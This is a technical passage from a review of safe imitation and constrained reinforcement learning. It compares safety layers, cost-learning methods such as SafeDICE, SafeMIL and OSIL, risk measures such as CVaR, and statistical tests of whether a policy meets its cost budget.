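It would take much less work to train an ordinary imitator and add the layer afterwards. Geiger and Straehle compare the two approaches by the total imitation cost over a run of T steps, where each step costs at most c_max under the cost function that the expert is assumed to minimise. If the policy trains with the layer and its occupancy measure is within a total variation distance ε of the expert's, its total cost differs from the expert's by at most 2εT c_max. If the layer is added only after training, the difference can grow with εT², up to the order of T c_max.

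In the paper's example of quadratic growth, a car follows another at a steady distance, and the imitator driving it has a small probability δ per step of accelerating by mistake. Without a safety layer, the car briefly gets too close and then recovers, as the imitator learned to do in training. A safety layer added after training blocks the dangerous state, and the only safe action left is to move onto the side strip. The imitator has no experience there, so the car never returns.

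With δ = 0.001, the car without a layer spends about 0.3 steps of a 100-step run and 0.6 steps of a 200-step run away from the expert's state. With the layer, it spends 4.9 and 18.8 steps away, so doubling the run almost quadruples the error, as in the classic bound for behaviour cloning.

The analysis assumes finitely many states and actions, and an expert that always acts safely. Geiger and Straehle expect training with the layer to have a larger advantage when the expert is unsafe. They may be right, but the linear bound is less useful then. By the earlier mismatch bound, if the expert takes unsafe actions 20% of the time, a safe learner's ε is at least 0.2. The linear bound also takes a small ε as given and doesn't guarantee that adversarial training will achieve it.

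### Correcting only at deployment

In practice, the difference between the two approaches can be small. Geiger and Straehle tested FAGIL on about 1,500 recorded trajectories of highway drivers. The table shows the results for their more flexible type of policy. Displacement is the average distance between the imitated and recorded positions over four seconds.

| Method | Displacement | Crashed or left the road |
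|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 0.44 | 11% |
| GAIL with a penalty for collisions | 0.53 | 11% |
| GAIL with a safety layer added afterwards | 0.59 | 0% |
| FAGIL, two versions | 0.57 and 0.58 | 0% |

The layer removes every crash but lowers accuracy somewhat. Using it in training improves accuracy by only 0.01 or 0.02, possibly because four seconds is too short for errors to compound. The other vehicles replayed their recorded paths, so they couldn't react to the imitator, and the researchers removed any vehicle that fell behind it. Computing one safe set took about 1.5 seconds on an ordinary processor, which is too slow for a real car, although Geiger and Straehle expect parallel code to cut this time substantially.

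A filter added afterwards can hurt performance far more in other tasks. In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) had a robot arm sort blocks while a person reached into the same space. Without a filter, the robot completed the task in 77% of trials, but every trial broke the safety rule at some point. A filter based on a control barrier function pushed the arm away from the person, and success fell to 43%. The arm often ended up in positions that the demonstrations didn't cover and couldn't recover. The paper's own filter only slows or stops the arm along its planned path, and with it the robot succeeded in 80% of trials.

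A correction can therefore cause problems when it leads the policy into unfamiliar states. Braking along the intended path avoids the side-strip problem without retraining, partly because Römer and colleagues gave the policy no direct information about its speed, so slowing the arm did not make its inputs unusual. This works when the obstacle eventually moves. If a fixed obstacle blocks the path, the robot would stop and stay there, a case Römer and colleagues leave to future work.

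Training with a projection causes a problem that Markgraf and colleagues call action aliasing. The robot near the wall may propose an acceleration of 0 or of −0.2, and projection turns both into −0.47. Both proposals have the same outcome, so the learner gets no signal that the second is closer to being safe. The usual remedy is to penalize the squared size of the correction, which restores that signal. A finite weight on this penalty is less of a problem than in Cao and Borrelli's comparison, because the projection still enforces the limit.

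Markgraf and colleagues also compared treating the projection as part of the environment with building it into the policy. The best achievable result is the same either way, and for some basic policy-gradient methods with stochastic policies, so are the training updates. With deterministic policies, aliasing does more harm when the projection is inside the policy, though a suitable penalty can make this approach match or beat treating the projection as part of the environment. Geiger and Straehle's boxes avoid some of the aliasing because different proposals within an unsafe box lead to different safe actions. But the layer's output jumps at the edges of the boxes, which they acknowledge may complicate training.

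### Planning with only the permitted actions

If there are only a few possible actions, the learner can leave out the forbidden ones when it plans. Kalweit, Werling and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Inverse Q-learning with Constraints*, do this in two stages. They first infer a reward from the demonstrations, assuming that the expert chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s,a)), where Q(s,a) is the total reward to expect from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The expert's choices then reveal differences in value:

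Q(s,a) − Q(s,b) = log π_E(a|s) − log π_E(b|s)

For the delivery robot's expert, the short route is worth log 4 ≈ 1.39 more than the long one. To get the reward for a single step, the method subtracts the value of what follows.

It then computes a second set of values in which every future choice must be a permitted one:

Q_C(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ max Q_C(s',a'), with the maximum over the permitted actions a' in the next state s'

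The final policy takes the permitted action with the highest Q_C. Planning with Q_C can earn more reward than using ordinary Q-values and filtering out forbidden actions only when choosing an action. Suppose turning left leads to a state where the best action is worth 10 but forbidden, and the only other action is worth 0. Turning right leads to a permitted action worth 6. An agent that filters ordinary Q-values turns left and gets 0, while an agent that plans with Q_C turns right and gets 6.

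Kalweit and colleagues tested the method on lane changes in a traffic simulator. The expert had learned to drive without a keep-right rule, but the imitator had to move right whenever there was a gap of at least 20 seconds. After training on 50,000 of the expert's decisions, the imitator never broke this rule in any test scenario across five training runs, and it drove only slightly slower than the expert. It still drove well when trained on 1,000 decisions, or about half an hour of driving.

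The policy can't select a forbidden lane change, so the absence of violations follows from the design. The small loss of speed under the rule is more informative. The test was also easier than one with a collision limit would be. Whether a lane change obeys the keep-right rule depends only on the current traffic, so the imitator needed no certified safe set, and separate controllers handled acceleration and collision avoidance. The method also relies on the inferred reward in whatever states the learner reaches by following the rule. On a highway, the expert has usually driven in the right-hand lane at some point, whereas the expert in the earlier corridor example never takes the detour.

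## Learning when the cost is not given

The methods so far need a cost for every step or a rule that marks each action as safe or unsafe. For some harms, such as toxic conversation or dangerous movements by a surgical robot, nobody can write down either one. Judging a whole run is often easier, and examples of bad runs tend to accumulate anyway, as when a dashboard camera records a crash or users report an offensive chatbot reply.

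When the cost is not given, a designer may have a few runs labelled as bad and many unlabelled runs, some good and some bad. Here a bad run is one that did the task well but broke the constraint. The learner has only these recordings, without rewards or costs, and cannot practise in the environment.

### Subtracting the bad runs

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDICE*, treat the unlabelled data as a blend. If q is the unknown share of bad behaviour and μ is again a scaled occupancy measure, then

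μ_mixed = (1 − q) μ_good + q μ_bad

so μ_good = (μ_mixed − q μ_bad) / (1 − q)

The learner minimises KL(learner‖μ_good), subject to the flow conditions. Maximising the learner's divergence from the bad runs would be simpler, but it can make training unstable because KL divergence has no upper limit.

For q, SafeDICE takes the largest value that leaves no negative entries after the subtraction, which is the smallest ratio of μ_mixed to μ_bad. This is exactly right if the bad runs include some state-action pair that good runs never visit. Otherwise, let m be the smallest ratio of good visits to bad visits over all pairs. The estimate of the good behaviour can then be off by a total variation distance of up to m. (The published bound, m/(1+m), is slightly too small because of a sign error in the proof.)

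Suppose the delivery robot takes the short route in 80% of the unlabelled runs and in every labelled run. SafeDICE sets q to 0.8, and its subtraction leaves only long runs. But the same data could also consist of 5/7 bad runs and 2/7 runs from a good policy that takes the short route 30% of the time, which just meets the budget of 3. In that case, SafeDICE would also remove the good policy's short runs, an error of 0.3 in the probability of taking the short route.

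This calculation doesn't use the budget. The budget only affects which runs a person labels as bad, and the labels don't record how far over budget a run was.

In practice, a classifier learns to distinguish the labelled pairs from the unlabelled ones, which gives the ratio of μ_bad to μ_mixed. A single convex minimisation then assigns a weight to every unlabelled pair, and the learner applies behaviour cloning to the weighted data. The method uses Lagrange multipliers for the flow conditions but not for cost.

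Jang and colleagues generated their data by training one policy to respect a constraint and another to ignore it. They used 2,000 to 5,000 unlabelled runs and 10 to 80 labelled runs per task. The table shows average costs over five training runs. The last column shows COptiDICE, an offline constrained learner that receives the true rewards and costs.

| Task | Good runs | Bad runs | Plain cloning | SafeDICE | COptiDICE |
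|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 72 | 317 | 184 | 155 | 98 |
| Walker | 56 | 378 | 152 | 69 | 78 |
| Quadruped | 97 | 324 | 178 | 148 | 130 |
| Goal | 14 | 108 | 51 | 39 | 49 |
| Button | 12 | 166 | 98 | 71 | 111 |

SafeDICE has a lower cost than cloning on every task, and on three tasks it even beats the learner that is given the costs. It closes 87% of the gap between cloning and the good runs on Walker but only 26% to 37% on the other four tasks, although some starting positions in Cartpole make a violation unavoidable. Its return stays within about two points of cloning's, on a scale where good performance is around 100, except on Button, where it is 71 compared with cloning's 89. Some loss is expected there because the good runs earn less than half as much reward as the bad ones.

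### Learning a cost by comparing groups of runs

A learner can also use the labelled runs to build a substitute cost function. Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2025), in *SafeMIL*, do this with multiple instance learning, in which labels apply to groups of items, called bags, and not to single items. Each of their bags holds 128 short segments of runs, all drawn either from the labelled set or from the unlabelled one. A network ĉ(s,a) gives every step a cost between 0 and 1, and a bag's score S is the average total cost of its segments. Training minimises

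−log( exp(S_bad) / (exp(S_bad) + exp(S_mixed)) )

which is small when the labelled bag scores higher than the unlabelled one.

Comparing bags of runs helps because some unlabelled runs are as bad as the labelled ones, so many comparisons between single runs would be uninformative or misleading. Even if only 5% of unlabelled runs are good, a bag of 128 has a 99.9% chance of containing at least one. Burnwal and colleagues conclude that the labelled bag has the higher score with the same probability, but this requires all bad runs to cost about the same. If their costs vary, a single good run in 128 changes the average by less than 1%, and chance differences between the bags could easily hide that change. In their tests, larger bags lowered the cost on a swimming task, but on PointGoal1 bags of 1 or 8 did slightly better than larger ones.

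The learner then clones the unlabelled runs, weighting each run τ by exp(−Ĉ(τ)/0.5), where Ĉ(τ) is its total learned cost. This is the exponential reweighting from the exact solution with KL(learner‖expert), except that λ is fixed at 2. If the learned costs of the delivery robot's two routes reach their extremes of 1 and 0, the robot will take the short route in 35% of runs, at a true cost of 3.5, whether the budget is 1 or 8.

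Burnwal and colleagues mention a version that discards runs above a threshold of learned cost, but their algorithm uses the weights instead. A threshold wouldn't be a budget in the usual sense, because the learned cost has no units. The comparisons show only which bag is worse, and when the segments have equal length, adding the same amount to every step's cost wouldn't change the loss. To translate a limit of three collisions into learned cost, someone would have to count collisions in at least some runs.

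The experiments used 50 labelled and 200 unlabelled runs per task from DSRL, a public collection of data for safe reinforcement learning. The table shows each method's average cost minus COptiDICE's. It also shows SafeMIL's return as a fraction of COptiDICE's, on a scale where a random policy scores 0. The "single runs" method learns a reward by ranking each unlabelled run above each labelled one.

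| Task | Plain cloning | SafeDICE | Single runs | SafeMIL | SafeMIL's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 14.7 | 6.9 | 9.3 | 1.2 | 0.99 |
| Swimmer | 89.8 | 142.6 | 60.4 | 10.2 | 0.87 |
| Ant | 38.5 | 41.0 | 25.7 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| PointCircle2 | 83.4 | 65.4 | 4.8 | 39.2 | 0.94 |
| PointGoal1 | 10.3 | 11.1 | 11.0 | 5.6 | 1.46 |
| PointButton1 | −10.7 | −11.1 | −15.1 | −10.3 | 0.95 |

SafeMIL has the lowest cost on four of the six tasks, by a wide margin on Swimmer and Ant. On PointCircle2, however, comparing single runs works far better than comparing bags. SafeDICE does little or no better than plain cloning on most tasks, perhaps partly because it had at most a tenth as many unlabelled runs as in its own tests. Burnwal and colleagues report that SafeMIL is a median of 3.7 times better than the best rival, but this figure is a ratio of excess costs, which becomes very large when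 the denominator is close to zero, as on Ant.

### A penalty without a budget

SafeDICE assumes that unlabelled runs are either good or bad, but real behaviour can fall in between, as when a driver goes through an amber light. Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026), in *OSIL*, therefore allow the unlabelled runs to have any mixture of costs. They kept every DSRL run that earned more than half the maximum reward and labelled 50 of the highest-cost runs as bad. On Walker2d, the labelled runs have an average cost of 616, compared with 125 for the full set. On PointGoal1, the averages are 84 for the labelled runs and 39 for the full set.

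OSIL learns its cost by comparing one labelled segment with one unlabelled segment at a time. An extra loss term trains the network to give neighbouring steps of a run similar representations. A second network, Q_c(s,a), predicts the total learned cost that follows an action.

OSIL starts from a proper CMDP, with a budget for the expected learned cost. It has no rewards to maximise, but it assumes that the unlabelled runs earn a lot, and a policy close to the one that produced them can't earn much less. The bound is

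J_r(π) ≥ J_r(π_mixed) − (2A/(1−γ)) √KL_max

where J_r is expected reward, A is the largest reward advantage of any action under π, and KL_max is the largest KL divergence between the two policies in any state. Burnwal and colleagues replace KL_max with an average over the recorded states, which turns reward maximisation into ordinary cloning. The policy then minimises

−E[log π(a|s)] + λ E[Q_c(s₀, π(s₀))]

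where s₀ is a run's first recorded state. The full Lagrangian also contains −λ times the budget. Leaving this term out makes no difference to the policy update, but an ordinary multiplier update would need it. OSIL instead sets

λ = λ̄ / mean[ exp( Q_c(s₀,a₀) − Q_c(s₀,π(s₀)) ) ]

where a₀ is the recorded action and λ̄ is a constant chosen by the designer. The price rises if the learner's actions look costlier than the recorded ones and falls if they look cheaper. If they look costlier by 1 everywhere, λ is 2.7 times λ̄, and if they look equally costly, λ equals λ̄. The budget has dropped out, so training is the same whether it was 3 or 8.

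OSIL's cloning term corresponds to KL(expert‖learner). With the true costs, the delivery robot would need λ ≈ 0.238 to take the short route in 30% of runs, but OSIL's rule provides no way to reach that value, so the designer has to find a suitable λ̄ by trial, much as with a fixed penalty weight. Burnwal and colleagues found that results on PointCircle2 were sensitive to λ̄, although the adaptive rule consistently gave lower costs than a fixed λ.

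The OSIL paper's graphs of cost and return cover the same six tasks as SafeMIL's. On average across those tasks, OSIL does nearly 2.8 times better than the best competing method, and its safety is close to that of a constrained learner given the true rewards and costs. The comparison did not include SafeMIL.

The more informative test replaced OSIL's learned cost with the true cost. This made almost no difference on the three speed-limit tasks and improved the results on PointCircle2. On PointGoal1 and PointButton1, both costs produced low-cost policies, but the policy trained with the learned cost earned less reward. One possible reason is that the labelled runs on these tasks have both higher reward and higher cost, so a network that learns to tell the two sets apart may penalise some behaviour that earns reward.

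The labels also have to cover the relevant dangers. On PointCircle2, OSIL's results got worse as the number of labelled runs fell from 50 to 5, but it still outperformed the other methods when a fifth of the labels were wrong. When the researchers labelled costly runs that also earned little reward, and added low-reward runs to the unlabelled data, no method learned a safer policy on either of the two tasks tested. A few labelled runs can't cover all the ways to do a task badly.

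None of these methods can help if every demonstration is bad in the same way. In the ten-cell corridor, all of the expert's runs cross the hazard, so the labelled and unlabelled runs look identical. SafeDICE's formula for the good behaviour becomes 0/0. The comparisons in SafeMIL and OSIL no longer distinguish the two sets, so the best learned cost is the same for every run, and both methods reduce to plain cloning.

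### Inferring the constraint from safe demonstrations

If nobody has labelled any bad runs, researchers usually assume that the demonstrations are safe. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) tries to recover the constraint from them, given the task reward. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines a cost function as valid exactly when the expert's policy is optimal under it. Any action that would earn more than the expert's choice must therefore break the constraint, or the expert would have taken it. Finding such a cost takes three nested optimisations, over the cost, the multiplier and the policy. A simpler method merges the cost and multiplier into a single correction to the reward. The upper bound that Yue and colleagues prove for the number of samples is smaller for this method by a factor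 of about 1/(1−γ)², or 10,000 when γ is 0.99. But a cost transfers more safely to a new environment. Suppose the learned correction subtracts 2 from a hazardous shortcut whose extra reward is 1. If the extra reward is 5 in the new environment, the correction no longer deters the agent, whereas a limit on the shortcut's cost still applies.

### Staying close to the demonstrations

SCOPIL, the 2025 method in which Papadopoulos and Vouros maximise reward under a limit on divergence, skips the inference. It solves

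maximise J_r(π) + H(π), subject to KL(π_E‖π) ≤ δ

where H(π) is the policy's entropy. The multiplier λ now responds to the divergence, so δ takes the place of the budget, but it puts no direct limit on cost. The published settings include a starting value for λ, 1.05, but no value for δ.

The test was a marble maze, in which the player tilts a board to roll a ball into a hole. In the simplest version, the ball must not cross a line or enter a circle. A person demonstrated 40 games, with one violation in total. SCOPIL averaged 0.09 violations per game over ten training runs, compared with 1.54 for ICRL and 1.99 for a learner that only maximised reward. SCOPIL also used an eighth as many training steps as ICRL. In a harder version with nine constraints, the demonstrations contained two violations in 40 games, but SCOPIL averaged 1.7 per game.

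It is less clear that adjusting the multiplier helped. With λ fixed at 1.05, SCOPIL averaged 0.15 violations in the simple maze, and the difference of 0.06 from the result with an adjusted multiplier is well within the variation between runs. Removing the part of the entropy bonus that SCOPIL includes in the constraint lowered the average to 0.04, but the policies were worse at reaching the hole from new starting positions.

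### Treating unfamiliar states as unsafe

A limit on average divergence doesn't help a learner get back to safety after it strays. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, designed SafeQIL for this purpose. A discriminator estimates the probability φ(s) that a state comes from the demonstrations. The learner's reward for a step is then, in effect,

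φ(s) r(s,a) + (1 − φ(s)) log φ(s)

In a clearly familiar state, the learner earns the task reward. In an unfamiliar one it pays a penalty, so actions that lead back to familiar states become more valuable. SafeQIL also finds the demonstrated state most similar to each unfamiliar one and discourages the learner from valuing the unfamiliar state more highly. (The printed formula selects the lowest cosine similarity, which would give the least similar state, but the text asks for the closest.)

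Some penalty remains even if the learner copies the expert perfectly, because a fully trained discriminator then outputs 0.5 everywhere. The learner therefore receives half the task reward minus 0.35 at every step.

The researchers recorded 40 human demonstrations for each of four Safety Gymnasium tasks. They compared SafeQIL with ICRL, VICRL (which infers a probability distribution over constraints), and a GAIL-style imitator. The table shows average cost followed by average reward over three training runs. For ICRL, it shows the results from whichever of two settings had the lower cost.

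| Method | PointGoal1 | PointCircle2 | CarButton1 | CarPush2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrator | 0, 11.4 | 0, 24.3 | 0, 14.1 | 0, 7.5 |
| Reward only | 49, 27.5 | 392, 58.8 | 299, 19.5 | 245, 1.5 |
| GAIL-style imitation | 45, 7.2 | 34, 11.9 | 98, 0.1 | 88, 0.8 |
| ICRL | 43, −0.5 | 34, 8.2 | 146, −15.8 | 179, 1.2 |
| VICRL | 63, 21.9 | 5, 26.3 | 35, −14.1 | 56, −9.1 |
| SafeQIL | 34, 5.3 | 29, 27.1 | 70, −3.8 | 57, −0.6 |

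SafeQIL has a lower average cost than ICRL on all four tasks. VICRL has a lower cost than SafeQIL on three of them, though the difference on CarPush2 is negligible and VICRL's reward is much worse on both car tasks. SafeQIL also does poorly on the car tasks: its reward is negative on both, and its cost on CarButton1 varies by ±73 between training runs. Papadopoulos and Vouros judge that SafeQIL balances reward and cost more stably, which is fair as a comparison with VICRL.

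The human demonstrations had no cost, so a budget based on the expert's measured cost would have been zero, while SafeQIL's policies had costs between 29 and 70. Limiting the values of unfamiliar states may not lower the average cost, and its clearer benefit was making the cost more consistent. On PointGoal1, the cost was 34 ± 3 for the full method and 29 ± 14 without the limit.

### What happens to an over-budget expert's violations

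Suppose the delivery robot's short route earns more reward. An expert with a budget of 8 would take it in 80% of runs, and an expert who ignored a budget of 3 might do the same. A learner that assumes the demonstrations are safe has to treat the two experts alike.

ICRL infers a constraint under which the expert is optimal. Since the short route earns more, an expert who takes it in only 80% of runs must be at a limit, so the inferred constraint allows the short route in exactly 80% of runs. In units of the true cost, this is a budget of 8, the same limit that CCIL would set from the expert's measured cost.

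SCOPIL can make the excess worse. It allows any policy within δ of the expert and picks the one with the highest reward. With δ = 0.1 and no entropy bonus, the robot would take the short route in 93.5% of runs, at a cost of 9.35. Setting δ to zero would bring that share back to 80%, but no value of δ would reduce it to the 30% that the operator wants.

SafeQIL can penalise the safe alternative. In the corridor, the discriminator scores the hazardous cells as familiar and the detour as unfamiliar. If φ is 0.01 on the detour, each step there gets a penalty of about 4.6, while steps through the hazard still earn part of the task reward.

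## What meeting an average budget does and does not ensure

The delivery robot meets its average budget of 3 by taking the short route in 30% of runs. Each of those runs costs 10, more than three times the budget, and the rest cost nothing.

An average budget of d puts some limit on bad runs. If costs can't be negative, at most a fraction d/x of runs can cost x or more, because a larger fraction would push the average above d. With a budget of 3, at most 30% of runs can cost 10 or more, and the robot is exactly at that limit. An operator who wants the budget to keep such runs to at most 1% would need to set it at 0.1.

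The average is also taken over starting points. Suppose 30% of deliveries start from a depot where the robot always takes the short route, and the rest start from one where it never does. The expected cost is still 3, but all the risk falls on one neighbourhood. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) notes that even an optimal policy can satisfy a limit on aggregate cost while individual runs break the safety condition. It therefore imposes the condition at every step, which brings back per-action guarantees.

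### Measuring the worst runs

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst fraction α of runs. If C is the total cost of a run, then

CVaR_α(C) = min_ν { ν + (1/α) E[ max(0, C − ν) ] }

The best threshold ν is the cost that separates the worst runs from the rest. For the delivery robot with α = 0.1 and ν between 0 and 10, the expression in braces is

ν + 10 × 0.3 × (10 − ν) = 30 − 2ν

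This is smallest at ν = 10, so the worst tenth of runs has an average cost of 10. With α = 0.5 the CVaR is 6, and with α = 1 it is the ordinary average, 3.

A limit of 3 on the average cost of the worst tenth of runs is much stricter than a limit of 3 on the average cost of all runs. Under the stricter limit, the robot could take the short route in only 3% of runs, for an overall average cost of 0.3. Its KL divergence from the expert would be 1.433, compared with 0.583 under the average budget.

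A chance constraint instead limits the probability that a run exceeds its budget. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) studies this constraint. If at most 5% of runs may cost more than 3, the robot can take the short route in 5% of runs, whether the hazard costs 10 or 1,000. CVaR would be higher for the costlier hazard. An almost-sure limit of 3, which applies to every run, would rule out the short route.

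Memoryless policies are enough for an average budget, but a limit on the worst runs, such as a CVaR limit, can also require a policy with memory. Suppose each run has two crossings, and the robot takes a hazardous shortcut costing 5 at each crossing half the time. If it decides independently at each crossing, the worst half of its runs has an average cost of 7.5. If it remembers its first choice and does the opposite at the second crossing, every run costs exactly 5. The two policies have the same occupancy measure and the same expected cost, so a method that compares only occupancy measures can't distinguish them. One remedy is to include the cost so far in the state.

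### Risk-sensitive adversarial imitation

Lacotte, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, added CVaR to GAIL. Their method, RS-GAIL, aims to

minimise E[C_π], subject to CVaR_α(C_π) ≤ CVaR_α(C_πE)

Here C_π and C_πE are the learner's and expert's total costs under the cost function that the expert is assumed to minimise. The learner doesn't know this function, so it tries to do well under whichever function it does worst on relative to the expert. There is no separate safety cost and no stated budget. A multiplier λ sets the weight of the worst runs relative to the average.

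Ordinary matching can leave small differences in occupancy that produce larger differences in risk. Suppose a careful expert takes the short route in 2% of runs and its imitator does so in 3%. Their average costs differ by only 0.1, but their average costs over the worst tenth of runs, the CVaR at α = 0.1, are 2 and 3. Lacotte and colleagues prove that the gap in CVaR can be at least 1/α times the distance between the occupancy measures, or ten times for α = 0.1.

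RS-GAIL therefore also compares occupancy measures that give bad runs more weight. One version uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, as GAIL does. The other uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. This version needs a discriminator whose output changes gradually with its input.

Lacotte and colleagues tested both versions on four simulated control tasks with added noise, setting α to 0.3. They used 100 demonstrations per task because only the worst runs provide information about the tail. The table shows CVaR for the Jensen–Shannon version, GAIL, and an earlier risk-averse method called RAIL, with 95% confidence intervals over ten random seeds. Lower values are better, and negative costs are rewards.

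| Task | Expert | GAIL | RAIL | RS-GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | −294 | −109 ± 36 | −163 ± 19 | −208 ± 17 |
| Pendulum | 401 | 1,495 ± 46 | 1,527 ± 56 | 1,419 ± 58 |
| Hopper | −5,590 | −4,913 ± 231 | −5,141 ± 215 | −5,202 ± 222 |
| Walker | −6,440 | −5,341 ± 352 | −6,012 ± 215 | −6,111 ± 202 |

RS-GAIL has the best CVaR on every task, but its interval overlaps at least one rival's on every task except CartPole. It was meant to match the expert and never does. The results look better when Lacotte and colleagues average only the best ten of the last 100 policies, but they choose a different ten for each measure. On Hopper and Walker, the objective gave CVaR a weight of only 0.05 relative to the average, so those tasks are a weak test of tail-risk control. The Wasserstein version of RS-GAIL, tested only on CartPole, reached −59 ± 27, compared with −30 ± 14 for a Wasserstein version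 of GAIL. Lacotte and colleagues suspect that the network for their version was too small.

A limit based on the expert's risk does not constrain the learner if the expert is too risky. The worst tenth of the delivery expert's runs average a cost of 10, the highest possible, so every policy meets the limit. Lacotte and colleagues leave to future work a learner that is deliberately more cautious than its expert.

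### Tail risk in later work

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, argue that CVaR at a single level captures only a small part of the expert's attitude to risk. They match the whole distribution of total rewards, using policies that track the reward collected so far. One of their algorithms is behaviour cloning with this running total added to the state.

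On 50 small random problems whose experts had memory, ordinary cloning was still an average distance of 0.068 from the expert's distribution with 10,000 demonstrations, while the version with a running total reached 0.005. When the experts had no memory, ordinary cloning was slightly closer, at 0.003 compared with 0.004. The practical algorithms need a known reward and a finite set of states. If they used cost in place of reward, they would also reproduce a reckless expert's bad runs.

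A stated limit can correct the expert's behaviour. In *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning*, Aboudonia and Hovakimyan (2026) require a drone's next position to be safe with a chosen probability. They replace this chance constraint with a stricter CVaR limit and penalise the learner for breaking it. The limit becomes a safety margin that grows as δ, the allowed probability of an unsafe position, shrinks. With two boundaries, the margin is about 6 times the assumed size of the disturbance for δ = 5%, and 14 times for δ = 1%.

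The expert flew in a circle that touched both boundaries. In simulation, policies trained without the safety term entered the unsafe region. The policy trained with it followed the circle but turned away near the boundaries. The researchers chose the size of the disturbance by trial and used a fixed penalty weight, so the result is not a guarantee of safety. The constraint also covers only one step ahead from the demonstrated states and does not limit the cost of a whole run.

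*Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* applies CVaR to individual time steps, for example to limit a robot's highest speeds. This is easier to fit into a Lagrangian method, but the fast steps can still all occur in the same few runs.

Rare bad runs are also hard to learn from. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that the usual estimates of CVaR and violation probability become unstable when violations are rare. CCIL, the basic Lagrangian imitator, collects only about two full-length runs per batch, so a version that limited cost in the worst tenth of runs would need far larger batches or a way to reuse older runs.

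### Testing whether a policy meets its budget

A designer can only estimate expected cost, and the estimate needs fresh runs of a fixed policy, with starting points like those it will meet in use. If the costs of n independent runs lie between 0 and R, Hoeffding's inequality states that the chance of the true expected cost exceeding the measured average by t or more is at most

exp( −2nt² / R² )

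For the delivery robot, R is 10. To be 95% confident that the true cost is no more than 0.5 above the average, a designer needs

n = 100 × log(20) / (2 × 0.5²) ≈ 600 runs

The policy then passes a budget of 3 only if its measured average is at most 2.5. A policy whose true cost is exactly 3 will almost always fail, so a designer has to train with a lower budget to pass.

The table shows how far above the average the robot's true cost could be with the numbers of runs in published work.

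| Runs | Example | Margin at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Each task in a robot simulation benchmark | 3.87 |
| 50 | Hardware tests of robot manipulation | 1.73 |
| 200 | Simulated tests of robot manipulation | 0.87 |
| 300 | Each policy in the RS-GAIL experiments | 0.71 |
| 600 | The calculation above | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | Cost estimates in a safe reinforcement learning study | 0.39 |

The first row comes from *RoboLab* (2026). That paper warns that ten runs measure a success rate only to within about 30 percentage points, and it recommends at least 100 runs for comparisons on one task. The next two rows come from *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), which describes both as one leading team's standard. The last row comes from *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026).

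Hoeffding's inequality is conservative because it uses only the range of costs. Since each of the robot's runs has a cost of either 0 or 10, a binomial test would need only about 230 runs for the same margin of 0.5. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) lists other intervals for bounded scores, including Bernstein and betting-based intervals.

When the range of possible costs is wide, Hoeffding's inequality can require far more runs than a normal approximation. A 1,000-step run in Safety Gym can have a total cost of up to 1,000, so Hoeffding's inequality would require about 240,000 runs for a margin of 2.5. If the costs varied as little as the PointGoal1 expert's, which have a standard deviation of 3.36, a normal approximation would give an estimate of about five runs.

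But the variation observed in test runs can be misleading. Suppose a policy crashes in 0.5% of runs, at a cost of 1,000 each time, and otherwise costs nothing. Its expected cost is 5, but there is a 61% chance that 100 test runs will include no crash, in which case the designer would measure an average cost and standard deviation of 0.

Running one policy many times also gives little evidence about whether the training method is reliable. Testing that requires training with many seeds, and Shao and colleagues used five. If all five seeds produce policies within budget, a failure rate as high as 45% is still plausible, because five seeds would all succeed 5% of the time at that rate.

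Repeated testing also makes it more likely that an over-budget policy will pass. If a designer tests 20 policies that are all slightly over budget, and each has a 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. Adding runs after an unwelcome result has a similar effect. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) offers a sequential test for comparing two policies, which lets researchers check the results as they arrive. The test needs up to 32% fewer trials than earlier methods. A budget test would need the same kind of correction for repeated checks.

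### Cost during training

A policy that passes this test may have exceeded the budget during training. Suppose the delivery robot learns over 1,000 runs, with an average cost of 8 in the first half and 3 in the second. Its final policy meets the budget, but the total cost of training is 5,500, when the budget would have allowed 3,000. The excess matters if the robot learns on real streets.

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) includes a standard way to compare how well algorithms avoid costly mistakes while learning. Shao and colleagues also report a cost rate, the total cost of training divided by the total number of steps. They found that LGAIL, which had a stated budget, often incurred higher costs during training than their own methods.

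Total excess cost can also be misleading. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that episodes under budget can cancel out episodes over budget. If the robot alternates between policies that cost 6 and 0, its total excess over a budget of 3 is zero, even though half of its policies are over budget. Adding up only the positive excesses avoids this cancellation.

Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* that most methods for constrained decision processes guarantee safety only once training has converged. Their method keeps every policy's expected cost within the budget during training, with high probability. It samples many possible models of the environment and requires the policy to meet a slightly tighter budget in all of them.

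On a real remote-controlled car, a practical version improved on its starting policy and stayed within its cost limit in tests with three seeds. A version that used only the average cost estimate had higher costs during training.

The guarantee requires at least one policy that is within budget under every plausible model. An over-budget expert can provide data for the models, but it can't serve as that policy. The method also learns from a reward, so an imitator would need to adapt it. If recordings are enough, behaviour cloning avoids the problem because the learner never acts during training.

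### Discounted and undiscounted budgets

Whether a policy is within budget can depend on when its costs occur. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the usual constraint with its own discount factor as well as a threshold. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99 and compare two policies:

| Policy | Undiscounted cost | Discounted cost |
|---|---|---|
| Costs 4 on the first step | 4 | 4.0 |
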